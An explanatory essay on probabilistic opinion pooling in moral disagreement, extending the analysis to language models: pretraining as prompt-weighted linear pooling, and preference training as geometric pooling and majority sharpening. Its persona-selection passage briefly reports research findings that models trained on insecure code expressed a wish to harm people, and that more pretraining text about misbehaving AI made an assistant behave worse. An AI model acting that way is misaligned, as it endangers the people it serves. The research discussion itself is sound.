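Elkin and Pettigrew discuss an example of this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Of a museum's 100 guards, 20 have good reason to believe that a guard named Albert is planning a theft, another 20 have good reason to suspect Bernard, and another 20 Cecil. So 60 guards believe that a colleague is planning a theft, but for each suspect, 80 guards do not believe that he is. Similarly, 60 percent of a town might think angling is wrong, with 20 percent objecting to the pain it causes, 20 percent to its effect on anglers' characters,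 and 20 percent to killing for fun. A survey should report the 60 percent, but a council that wants to ban angling has to give reasons, and most of the town would reject each of them.

### Pooling the reasons first

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose premise-based pooling as an alternative. The group classifies some claims as basic and pools its members' credences in each of them separately. It then assigns the other claims credences that are coherent with the results. Event-wise independence applies only to the basic claims. One reason for this restriction is that if people's beliefs about the basic claims shape their other beliefs but not the other way round, the other beliefs add no relevant information about the basic claims. Another is that the group reasons from premises to conclusions, as a rational person might.

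Suppose the group in the earlier example treats the premise and the conditional of the angling argument as basic. As before, the biologist gets a weight of 0.8 on the premise, and the philosopher gets a weight of 0.8 on the conditional.

| | Premise | Conditional | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Philosopher | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
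| Premise-based, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Premise-based, expert weights | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

With expert weights, coherence requires only that the group's credence in the conclusion be at least 0.52. To get a single figure, the group must also decide how the basic claims are related. Dietrich and List suggest using an estimate of their correlation, which could come from the members' own credences. Suppose the members and the group all treat the premise and the conditional as independent. The group's credence that both are true is then 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58. Angling might also be wrong for some other reason. Each member has credence 0.18 that both claims are true and 0.82 that at least one is false. Of that 0.82, 0.02 goes to cases in which angling is still wrong. If the group applies the same proportion to its remaining 0.42, its credence in the conclusion rises by 0.01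 to 0.59.

So the group thinks that angling is probably wrong, although both its members think it probably isn't. This is sensible if the aim is truth, because each member's doubts were mainly about the part of the argument that the other understands better. But it is hard to defend as a way of representing the members fairly.

Earlier, these expert weights made the group's credences incoherent because the group also pooled the conclusion directly. Premise-based pooling removes that problem, but Dietrich and List prove that the group would still have to give up these weights if it had to be certain that one basic claim is true given another whenever all its members are. Such certainty would be strange for claims as different as the premise and the conditional, so the group seems to lose little by dropping that requirement.

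Who should decide which claims are basic is a harder question. Dietrich and List admit that no purely formal test can settle which claims are basic and that people may disagree. They mention a grammatical test that counts a claim as basic if a natural language can express it without building it from other sentences with words such as "and", "or" and "not". All three angling claims pass this test, including the everyday conditional. In their parallel example about carbon dioxide and Arctic ice, they treat all three claims as premises. If we do the same for angling, the group must pool the conclusion directly, and the group's credence in it goes back to 0.2.

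We get 0.59 only by treating the conclusion as derived, on the grounds that people infer it from the other two claims. But some people reason in the opposite direction. They may be surer that angling is wrong than of any theory about fish, and take its wrongness as evidence that fish can be wronged. If the group treated the premise and the conclusion as basic, with the same expert weights on the premise, its credences in them would be 0.76 and 0.2. To be coherent, its credence in the conditional could then be at most 0.44, although the philosopher, who knows most about the conditional, has a credence of 0.9 in it.

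Whoever chooses the basic claims can therefore move the group's credence in the conclusion from 0.2 to 0.59, a much larger change than the chair could make in the tax fraud case.

### Agreement for different reasons

Dietrich and List suggest that a group might reasonably apply even the safest-looking axiom, consensus preservation, only to basic claims, because agreement on other claims can be "spurious". Suppose Ruth is certain that angling is wrong because fish can be wronged, and certain that it doesn't make people callous. Sam is certain that fish can't be wronged, but also certain that angling is wrong because it makes people callous. If they pool their credences in these two reasons with equal weights, the group has credence 0.5 in each. If it also treats the reasons as independent and considers no others, its credence that angling is wrong is only 0.75. A rule that preserves their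 consensus would make it 1, although Ruth and Sam each think the other's argument fails.

People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about both facts and values. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Jasper and Kamal are deciding whether to see a film called *Ocean*, which is either a nature documentary or a heist movie. Jasper values the documentary at 3 and the heist movie at −5, and has credence 0.75 that it is a documentary. Kamal's values and credences are swapped. Each expects a value of 1 from going and 0 from staying at home, so both want to go. But their linear pool gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, which makes the expected value of going −1 on either person's values. According to a result by Philippe Mongin, no pooling rule that returns a single set of credences can always respect shared preferences when people's values differ, as they often do in moral disputes.

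Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, find a similar problem when an agent is unsure which moral theory is right. They argue that the agent's credences in moral theories should depend on context. For example, theories that judge acts by their consequences assume we can predict those consequences, and often we can't. Once context affects the credences, the agent can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer one act to another if every theory ranks the first higher.

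For example, suppose a consequentialist theory scores two acts at 10 and 9, and a theory of duties scores them at 2 and 1. Both theories prefer the first act. But the first act's consequences are hard to predict, so the agent gives the consequentialist theory a weight of 0.2 for that act and 0.8 for the second, with the remaining weight going to the theory of duties. The weighted scores are 3.6 and 7.4, so the agent prefers the second act. Szabo and Modgil see the violation as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. They blame aggregation methods that ignore context.

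Ethics also makes it harder to decide which shared judgments of independence a group should preserve. Dietrich and List would keep only those that reflect causal structure. But the wrongness of white lies neither causes nor is caused by anything about fish, so this test gives little guidance about moral claims. We could instead ask whether the reasons for the two claims overlap, but people disagree about that too.

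### Shared evidence and private evidence

Dietrich and List think that external Bayesianity, which makes the order of pooling and learning irrelevant, suits people who have the same information but interpret it differently. Many people who disagree about morality are in this position. Nora and Omar could read the same research on fish, agree about all of it and still disagree about angling. If both then read a new study, their group credence shouldn't depend on whether they pooled their opinions before or after reading it.

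But the axiom also assumes that people agree on what new evidence shows. In Dietrich and List's model, members can start with different credences, but must agree on how probable the evidence would be in each possible world. That is reasonable for a study of fish nerves, but often not for a moral argument. Suppose Ruth and Sam both feel uneasy when they imagine a hooked fish. Ruth thinks this unease would be twice as likely if angling were wrong, so she doubles her odds that it is. Sam thinks the unease comes from his upbringing and would be equally likely either way, so his odds stay the same. If they pool geometrically after updating, the group's odds rise by a factor of 1.41, the geometric average of 2 and 1. If they pool first, they can't update the group's odds until they agree on a factor, and the axiom doesn't determine which one to use.

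When members have separate private evidence, external Bayesianity is the wrong requirement. If each member learns something different that doubles their odds, the group should count every piece of evidence. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people watch different tosses of the same coin. One sees 20 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 80 in 200. Geometric pooling with equal weights treats this as 50 heads in 150 tosses instead of 100 in 300, so it discards half the evidence.

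Unanimity preservation also looks doubtful in such cases. Elkin and Pettigrew cite David Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97 percent confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96 percent confident. The colleague's opinion should arguably raise the doctor's confidence, but averaging lowers it.

People may have private evidence about moral questions too. Suppose two people have credence 0.9 that it is wrong to keep a dying patient alive against the patient's wishes, one after nursing a parent and the other after years of work on a hospital ward. Multiplicative pooling suits them if these experiences are separate evidence, but it wouldn't if both had got their opinion from the same church. Most moral opinions probably come from a mixture of personal experience and shared upbringing. Dietrich and List say that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling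 is right when some members share evidence that others lack, and we rarely know enough about where moral opinions come from to construct a better rule.

### Weights for moral experts

Elkin and Pettigrew review a debate about disagreement that bears on whether some people's moral opinions should count for more. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each friend must judge the other's reliability without relying on the disputed calculation, and should therefore give both answers equal credence. Thomas Kelly replies that how much credence each answer deserves depends on all the evidence, including how good each person's reasoning was. Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and she argues that the denial is itself evidence that the colleague is not an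 equally good judge.

The case for moral expertise resembles Kelly's and Lackey's arguments. Someone who knows the facts, has studied the arguments on both sides and notices contradictions seems more likely to be right about the morality of angling than someone who has never thought about it. A person who sees nothing wrong with torturing animals for fun seems rather like Harry.

But the friends in the restaurant can check the bill with a calculator, and they may know who has usually been right before. In the horse-racing example, Daniel earned extra weight when the newspaper reported that Sugar had won. We have no comparable way to find out who was right about a moral question, so we tend to identify moral experts by whether they agree with us, which Christensen's condition forbids. Someone who thinks that animal suffering matters as much as ours will trust Singer's judgment more than a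 keen angler will. Besides, if the aim is to represent people fairly, even real expertise may not justify extra weight.

Expertise is easier to establish on factual questions than on moral ones, and premise-based pooling lets a group give experts more weight on the factual questions alone. "Fish can be wronged" combines the factual question of whether fish feel pain with the moral question of whether feeling pain is enough for a creature to be wronged. A group could give biologists more weight on the first question and everyone equal weight on the second. The earlier weight of 0.8 for the biologist on the whole premise was too high, unless the biologist is also a good moral philosopher.

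### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Of the rules Elkin and Pettigrew consider, none that combines the members' credences into a single set satisfies all their axioms. The only method that does is a form of imprecise pooling, in which the group keeps all its members' credences without combining them. They conclude that "no strategy does everything" and recommend choosing a rule by looking directly at what the pooled credences are for. A newspaper reporting what a town thinks about angling could reasonably use a linear pool with equal weights. A resident who wants to know whether angling is wrong would also need to know why the others think what they do, and whether they reached their opinions independently.

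## Next-token prediction as linear pooling with weights that change with the prompt

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, comes close to imposing a pooling rule, even though nobody chooses one. Developers train a network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is only later trained on people's ratings.

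If we treat the training text as the work of many authors, an ideal base model is a linear pool of what those authors would write next. But the weights depend on the prompt, the text the model continues. Two questions about the same act can therefore get inconsistent answers, even if every author is coherent.

### The training penalty

At each position in a training text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then applies a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty, which is called the cross-entropy.

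Suppose a certain stretch of text occurs 1,000 times in the collection, followed by "Yes" 300 times and by "No" 700 times. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.3 × ln q − 0.7 × ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.76 when q is 0.1, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 0.61 when q is 0.3. The last value is the minimum, because the slope is zero only when 0.3 ÷ q = 0.7 ÷ (1 − q), which gives q = 0.3. With more than two possible tokens, the penalty is still lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. A model that was certain of "No" would guess right as often as possible, but its penalty would be infinite whenever "Yes" came next.

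### From many authors to one average

The frequencies combine the habits of everyone who wrote the text. By the law of total probability,

P(next token | prompt) = sum over authors of P(author | prompt) × P(next token | author, prompt)

The first factor is the share of the prompt's occurrences that come from a given author, and the second is how often that author continues the prompt this way. The shares are never negative and sum to 1, so they are the weights of a linear pool.

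Suppose strict authors answer "yes" to "Is it wrong?" 90 percent of the time and lenient authors 20 percent of the time. If each group wrote 500 of the 1,000 texts that contain the question, those texts have 450 + 100 = 550 "yes" answers, so an ideal model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55.

We can reach the same result by asking which single set of probabilities is closest to all the authors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from an author to the model is

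sum over tokens of P(token | author) × ln(P(token | author) ÷ P(token | model))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between an author's distribution and the model's is the average, under the author's probabilities, of the logarithm of the author's probability divided by the model's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* proves that the linear pool minimizes the weighted sum of these divergences. The logarithm splits into two terms, and the one with only the author's probabilities doesn't depend on the model, so it is enough to minimize the weighted sum of the authors' cross-entropies with the model. Each cross-entropy is linear in the author's probabilities, so this sum equals the cross-entropy of the authors' weighted average with the model, which is lowest when the model equals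 that average.

With equal weights, the average divergence from the strict and lenient authors to the pool is 0.275 for the linear pool of 0.55 and 0.281 for the geometric pool of 0.6. Measuring each divergence in the opposite direction would favor the geometric pool. Pretraining uses the divergence from the authors to the model because the authors supply the text. Also for this reason, no author has a veto, since a model that gave zero probability to a word that even one author uses would incur an infinite penalty.

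An "author" here can also be a group of people or a character. *SoK* (2023) describes a language model as a mixture of writing styles, one for each author or demographic group. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "persona" for the characters a model learns to simulate, which include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. The formula holds however we group the texts, so we learn little about any particular network from the formula alone. It becomes informative if the groups have different moral opinions and write different prompts.

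### Fixed weights for whole texts

Before there is a prompt, the ideal model's probability for a complete text is

P(text) = sum over authors of P(author) × P(text | author)

Each author's weight is their share of the collection. These weights are the same for every possible text, as Dietrich and List require of a linear pool, so the probabilities are coherent. But the possible worlds of this pool are texts, not ways that morality might be.

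A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, as the evidence about fish changed Ruth's and Sam's, so authors who were more likely to write the prompt get more weight. Suppose strict and lenient authors each wrote half of the texts in the collection, and "Is it wrong?" appears in 7 of every 10,000 texts by strict authors and 3 of every 10,000 by lenient ones. When this question is the prompt, the weight on strict authors rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

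The idea comes from research on in-context learning, in which language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, if a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the first Bayesian account of this ability, according to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). Its equation averages over hidden "concepts", such as the typical structure of a short biography, and weights each concept by its probability given the prompt. Replacing concepts with authors gives the earlier formula for the next token.

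### How "wrong" and "permissible" can add up to 1.28

Suppose strict authors wrote 70 percent of the texts that contain "Is it wrong?" and lenient authors wrote 70 percent of the texts that contain "Is it permissible?" We ask a model each question in a separate conversation.

| Probability of "yes" | "Is it wrong?" | "Is it permissible?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict authors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
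| Lenient authors | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Pool with fixed equal weights | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Pool with weights that follow the question | 0.69 | 0.59 | 1.28 |

The figures in the last row are 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. Every author is coherent, and the model matches its training text perfectly, but its two answers add up to 1.28.

This doesn't violate the laws of probability, because the two answers concern different sets of texts. Similarly, 90 percent of the customers in a vegetarian restaurant could think angling is wrong while 90 percent of those in a fishing tackle shop think it is permissible. The two numbers are incoherent only if someone reads them as credences in a claim and its negation.

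For two groups of authors, the total is

1 + (change in the strict authors' weight) × (difference between the groups' answers)

where the change is their weight for "Is it wrong?" minus their weight for "Is it permissible?". Here that is 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.28. If lenient authors were instead the main source of "Is it wrong?" and strict authors of "Is it permissible?", the total would be 0.72. It is exactly 1 if the groups agree or if both questions give them the same weights. The largest errors should therefore occur with controversial acts and with questions that different kinds of people ask.

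Weights that change with the prompt are worse than those of a group that trusts a biologist on one claim and a philosopher on another. Both can produce incoherent credences, but the group can at least use the same weights for a claim and its negation, while a prompted model may not.

The model's probabilities for the angling argument can also be incoherent. Suppose Nora's and Omar's camps together wrote 80 percent of the texts on whether fish can be wronged, Nora's and Lena's camps together wrote 80 percent of those on the conditional, and Nora's camp wrote 30 percent of those on whether angling is wrong. An ideal model assigns 0.8 to both the premise and the conditional, so coherence requires at least 0.6 for the conclusion, but the model assigns it 0.3.

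Event-wise independence may also fail, depending on why people write a question. If their other moral opinions don't affect whether they write it, the answer depends only on what they say about that question, and only coherence is lost. But if vegetarians ask more often than others whether angling is wrong, people's opinions about meat affect the weights, and event-wise independence fails too.

Alternatives within one prompt use the same weights, so none of this applies to them. If the question is "Is it wrong or permissible?", the probabilities of the two answers can't add up to more than 1.

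### Evidence that models infer an author

So far this is arithmetic about an ideal model. Whether a real network tracks who might have written the prompt is an empirical question.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each listing ten claims by a single unnamed author. A third of the authors believed one set of claims, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent fitted the first type of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy.

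The network therefore imitated one author within each article, but different articles contradicted each other. Andreas concludes that if a model learns from people with incompatible beliefs, we have no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given claim.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) studies larger models and comes closer to moral questions. The researchers asked models whether they would make various statements. The prompts included up to 128 earlier answers that fitted one persona, such as a moral nihilist. A Bayesian formula, in which each answer shifts weight towards that persona, predicted Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" with an average correlation of 0.98 on data held out from the fitting. This is good evidence that the weights shift with the prompt.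 But the researchers estimated the formula's parameters from the model's own behavior, so we can't tell from this result whether the weights match the shares of real authors.

Neither experiment measured who writes "Is it wrong?" and who writes "Is it permissible?", so the 70 percent figures in the example are assumptions.

### Reasoning before answering

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability that the final answer is "yes" is then

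P(yes | prompt) = sum over chains of reasoning of P(chain | prompt) × P(yes | prompt, chain)

This is another linear average, over chains of reasoning instead of authors. Suppose there are only two chains, one about suffering and one about custom. Strict authors follow "Is it wrong?" with the chain about suffering 80 percent of the time, and lenient authors do so 30 percent of the time.

| Chain | Probability | Weight of strict authors afterwards | Probability of "yes" |
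|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Custom | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.69 |

A single answer can look much more or less confident than before, but the average is still 0.69. If the average for "Is it permissible?" is also unchanged, the two averages still add up to 1.28, so reasoning hasn't made the model coherent.

This result assumes that authors who reason first are the same mix of people as authors who answer at once, and that reasoning doesn't change their answers. An instruction such as "Think step by step" may shift weight towards people who write textbooks. People also change their minds when they reason. A real network can also do more computation when it writes out intermediate steps, so reasoning may correct errors that an ideal model wouldn't make.

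Reasoning can also shift a real model's probabilities when it adds no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) considers a model that has seen the results for half the patients in a drug trial and must predict another patient's result. The model could first invent results for several more patients. These contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change a Bayesian model's prediction. In tests on simple artificial data, the predictions of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 were stable after short invented sequences but sometimes drifted after longer ones.

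Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction but argue that models can still come close to it. They gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 random digits and compared their probabilities for the next digit with those of an exact Bayesian predictor. The extra penalty was only 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction. That is small for a prediction task, but approximation errors of this size could by themselves produce a good deal of incoherence. A model that gives a probability of 0.58 where the exact answer is 0.5 has an extra penalty of about 0.02 bits. If it made the same error on a claim and on its negation, the two probabilities would add up to 1.16 instead of 1.

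### Writing "yes" and believing it

The pool averages what authors write, which can differ from what they believe. An author with credence 0.9 that an act is wrong will probably answer "yes" every time rather than nine times in ten. If strict authors always answer "yes" to "Is it wrong?" and lenient authors always answer "no", the weights in the example give 0.7 for "wrong" and 0.7 for "permissible", which sum to 1.4. The pool is still linear, but its inputs are closer to verdicts than to credences. The incoherence is greater because the authors' answers are further apart than their credences.

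Some text doesn't express its author's opinion. A novelist may write a cruel character's defense of cruelty, and Andreas notes that training collections include text written with no particular communicative intention. So it is often better to think of the pool's members as personas than as people.

### Who writes, and how often

People who never write about a subject have no weight in a model's predictions about it. Suppose 250 people in a town of 1,000 think angling is wrong. One in five of them writes about it online, but only one in fifty of the others does. That makes 50 texts against angling and 15 in its defense. A model trained on these texts would give "Angling is wrong" a probability of 0.77, although only a quarter of the town believes it. People who are unsure may write "it depends", but they get no weight if a researcher rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to 1.

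Duplicated text has the opposite effect. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* points out that splitting an author into identical copies leaves a linear pool unchanged if the copies divide the author's original weight among them. Copies on the web don't divide a weight this way. If a strict author and a lenient author each write one page, but the strict page appears on nine websites, the probability of "wrong" rises from 0.55 to 0.83. Marks and his co-authors report that when Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the share of pretraining text describing AI systems behaving badly, the resulting assistant behaved worse. More text about good behavior made the assistant behave better.

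Training on machine-written text adds earlier models to the pool. If an earlier model had the same weights and sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its text would leave the pooled probabilities unchanged. But a model that always gives its most probable answer would say "yes" every time to both questions, even though its probabilities of "yes" are only 0.69 for "wrong" and 0.59 for "permissible". If 30 percent of the texts containing each question came from a model that answered this way, the sum of the two pooled probabilities would rise from 1.28 to 1.50.

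If silence and duplication change an author's weight by the same factor for every question, the model's pool misrepresents public opinion but remains coherent. It becomes incoherent when the effect differs between questions, for example if people who think angling is wrong often write about it but rarely use the word "permissible".

### One learned view

A more serious objection is that a real network may not keep different writers' opinions separate. The derivation assumes, as Xie and colleagues do, that the model fits its training text exactly. But most users' questions never appear word for word in that text, so the network has no frequencies to match and has to generalize. The simplest way might be to learn a single estimate of how wrong each act is and use it however the question is worded.

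Two theoretical results are relevant here, but neither establishes that a network separates strict authors from lenient ones when it answers a new moral question. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives error bounds for a simplified network trained on a mixture of task types. The bounds depend on the number and length of the training prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Bayesian prediction as something a network learns to approximate in pretraining, not a calculation it carries out when it answers. The approximation works well on familiar kinds of task and inherits the assumptions built into the training mixture.

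Later training may also reduce the number of authors that matter. According to *the persona selection model*, this training shifts weight towards personas that would behave as the training examples do, but the prompt can still change the distribution over personas. In a scenario quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, later training instead fixes the author as one particular AI assistant. If that happened completely, the wording of a question would no longer change the weights.

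Another commenter in that discussion objects that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people, supposedly because such code suggests a malicious author. But most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory would also have fitted if the models had remained harmless. A defender replies that the theory would have had more trouble explaining the opposite of some other findings. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century.

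The same objection applies to the 1.28 example, because a mixture of authors can produce any total between 0 and 2 with suitable weights. To test the idea properly, researchers would first need to estimate the weights by searching an open training collection for texts that contain each question and judging their authors' views from the rest of what they wrote. They could then predict the total before asking the model.

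### Other explanations for a total that isn't 1

A model's answers could also fail to add up because the model is biased towards one answer. Marks and colleagues describe a model that answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, apparently because of a strong bias towards "No" in simple arithmetic questions, and then corrected itself. A similar bias in moral questions would lower the probabilities of both "wrong" and "permissible" and push their total below 1, even if all the authors agreed.

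Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, suggest another explanation for the incoherent numbers that models give when asked about future events. In their account, adapted from a theory of human judgment, a prior pulls every estimate towards 0.5. If it moves each number a fifth of the way, credences of 0.3 in "seriously wrong", 0.3 in "slightly wrong" and 0.6 in "wrong" become 0.34, 0.34 and 0.58, so the first two no longer add up to the third. But "wrong" and "not wrong" become 0.58 and 0.42, which still sum to 1. A symmetric pull therefore can't produce a total of 1.28 for a claim and its negation, as weights that change with the prompt can.

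Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by putting the same description of an author before both questions. Suppose strict authors are 99 times as likely as lenient ones to have written the description. Their weight is then 0.996 for "Is it wrong?" and 0.977 for "Is it permissible?", and the total falls from 1.28 to 1.01. A description that strongly suggested a lenient author would also bring the total near 1. If the cause were a general bias towards "No", neither description should make much difference.

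## Preference training and geometric pooling

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If developers fit a separate reward for each person and averaged them, the trained model would be a geometric pool of those people's preferences. In practice they usually fit a single reward to everyone's ratings, and the result is closer to a majority vote.

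### Rewards and the penalty for drifting

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, developers train the pretrained model on a set of high-quality answers. Next, the model writes two answers to each prompt, people choose the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores.

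A model trained only to get high scores would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The last step therefore includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was after the first step. Training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence from the model to the reference

This is the same Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as in pretraining, except that the average is now over the model's own probabilities. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

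Researchers call a model's probabilities for its possible answers its policy. The policy that maximizes the quantity above is

probability of an answer = its reference probability × e^(its reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, call this policy Q and solve the formula for the reward:

reward = β × ln(Q ÷ reference probability) + β × ln Z

If we substitute this into the training objective, the reference cancels out and leaves

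β × ln Z − β × KL divergence from the model to Q

The first term doesn't depend on the model's policy. The divergence is zero if the model's policy is Q and positive otherwise, so Q is the best policy.

For a yes-or-no question, the ideal policy multiplies the reference's odds of "yes" by e^(d ÷ β), where d is the reward for "yes" minus the reward for "no". If the reference gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and d is 1, the ideal policy gives "yes" 0.40 when β is 1 and 0.65 when β is 0.5. Real training moves towards the ideal policy but stops before reaching it.

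### Averaging people's rewards

Now imagine that each person has a reward of their own, r₁ for the first person and so on, and that the developers train on a weighted average of these. The ideal policy, before rescaling, is

reference × e^((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) ÷ β) = (reference × e^(r₁ ÷ β))^w₁ × … × (reference × e^(rₙ ÷ β))^wₙ

The two sides are equal because the weights sum to 1, so the powers of the reference policy on the right multiply to give the reference policy itself. Each bracket on the right is the policy that training on one person's reward alone would produce, so the right-hand side is the geometric pool of those policies.

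Pretraining leads to a linear pool because its divergence is measured from the authors' distributions to the model's. In preference training, the model generates the text, so the divergence is measured from the model to each person's preferred policy. This penalizes the model heavily for giving answers that any one of those policies makes very improbable.

Suppose three equally weighted people want the model to answer "yes" to a moral question with probabilities of 0.999, 0.4 and 0.4. The linear pool is 0.60. The corresponding odds are 999, 0.667 and 0.667, and their geometric mean is 7.6, so the geometric pool is 0.88. The one adamant person moves the geometric pool well beyond what either of the others wanted. If that person wanted 0.9 instead of 0.999, the geometric pool would be only 0.61.

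This gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the adamant person claimed to want 0.999999, the geometric pool would rise to 0.99, while the linear pool would stay at 0.60. The numbers also don't have to be credences. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that angling is wrong might want the model to say so every time, or never to take sides.

Adding the rewards instead of averaging them would have a stronger effect. With a uniform reference, which treats both answers as equally likely, this would be multiplicative pooling: the three people's odds would multiply, giving "yes" a probability of 0.998. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) studies a formula of the same form, with a prior in place of the reference and pieces of evidence in place of people. Roche notes that weights that sum to 1 suit largely redundant evidence and give cautious predictions otherwise. Giving each piece a weight of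 1 assumes that the pieces are independent, and can make the predictions overconfident.

### Pooling one question at a time

Geometric pooling over possible worlds always gives coherent credences. But the training formula applies to each prompt separately, and the two answers are the only "worlds" for a yes-or-no prompt. Geometric pooling one question at a time does not guarantee coherence.

Suppose Ruth wants the model to output "yes" for the premise of the angling argument with probability 0.99, and for the conditional and the conclusion with probability 0.5. Sam wants 0.5 for the premise, 0.99 for the conditional and 0.5 for the conclusion. Both sets of numbers are coherent.

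| | Premise | Conditional | Conclusion | Lowest coherent value for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Sam | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Linear pool | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Geometric pool, one question at a time | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The model would be confident of the premise and the conditional but undecided about what follows from them. As with a low temperature, the probabilities of a claim and its negation would still sum to 1, at least with a uniform reference, because swapping "yes" and "no" only inverts the odds.

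So even idealized preference training, with a separate reward for each person, satisfies event-wise independence but not coherence, whereas geometric pooling over worlds is coherent but violates event-wise independence.

### One reward model for everyone

Developers rarely know any individual's reward. They combine comparisons from many raters and fit one reward model to them. Raters often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 percent from two projects that used trained raters.

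The standard reward model assumes that

probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = e^(reward of A) ÷ (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Developers fit it by minimizing cross-entropy, as in pretraining, so with enough data on a pair of answers its prediction matches the share of raters who prefer A. If 60 percent prefer "yes" to "no", the gap between the two rewards is the log-odds of that share, ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether the 60 percent felt strongly or barely cared.

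Putting this gap into the formula for the ideal policy gives

odds of "yes" = reference odds × (odds of the share)^(1/β)

With a uniform reference and β = 1, the model outputs "yes" with probability 0.60, the same as the share. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the probability rises to 0.98. A low β moves the probability towards the majority answer, as a low sampling temperature does, but the effect is built into the network and remains when a user samples at a temperature of 1.

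The share is a linear pool, but what it pools depends on how people make comparisons. If they choose "yes" as often as they would want the model to say it, the share is the average of their probabilities. If they always choose the answer they favor, it is the fraction of people who favor "yes". For the three people with probabilities of 0.999, 0.4 and 0.4, the share is about 0.6 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

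| Method, with a uniform reference | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Average of the three rewards | 0.88 |
| One reward model, people choose in proportion to their probabilities, β = 1 | 0.60 |
| One reward model, people choose in proportion to their probabilities, β = 0.1 | 0.98 |
| One reward model, people always choose the answer they favor, β = 1 | 0.33 |
| One reward model, people always choose the answer they favor, β = 0.1 | 0.001 |

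In the last two rows, the adamant person is outvoted two to one. A minority that feels strongly therefore has more influence if developers average rewards than if they count comparisons.

If β = 1, the reference is uniform and the same consistent raters judge every question, the model's probabilities would equal the shares of raters who accept each claim, and so would be coherent. Each of these conditions can fail. Sharpening alone can break coherence, and if different raters judge different questions, the weights change from claim to claim.

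### The influence of the reference model

Reference models are never uniform in practice, and Xiao and colleagues show that this biases the result even when the reward model is perfect. If 40 percent of raters prefer "yes" but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.99, the trained model gives it 0.985 at β = 1, so the raters have hardly any effect. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a minority's preferences have practically no effect on the trained model. A majority can also lose out if the reference model favors the other answer, as the 60 percent who prefer "no" do here.

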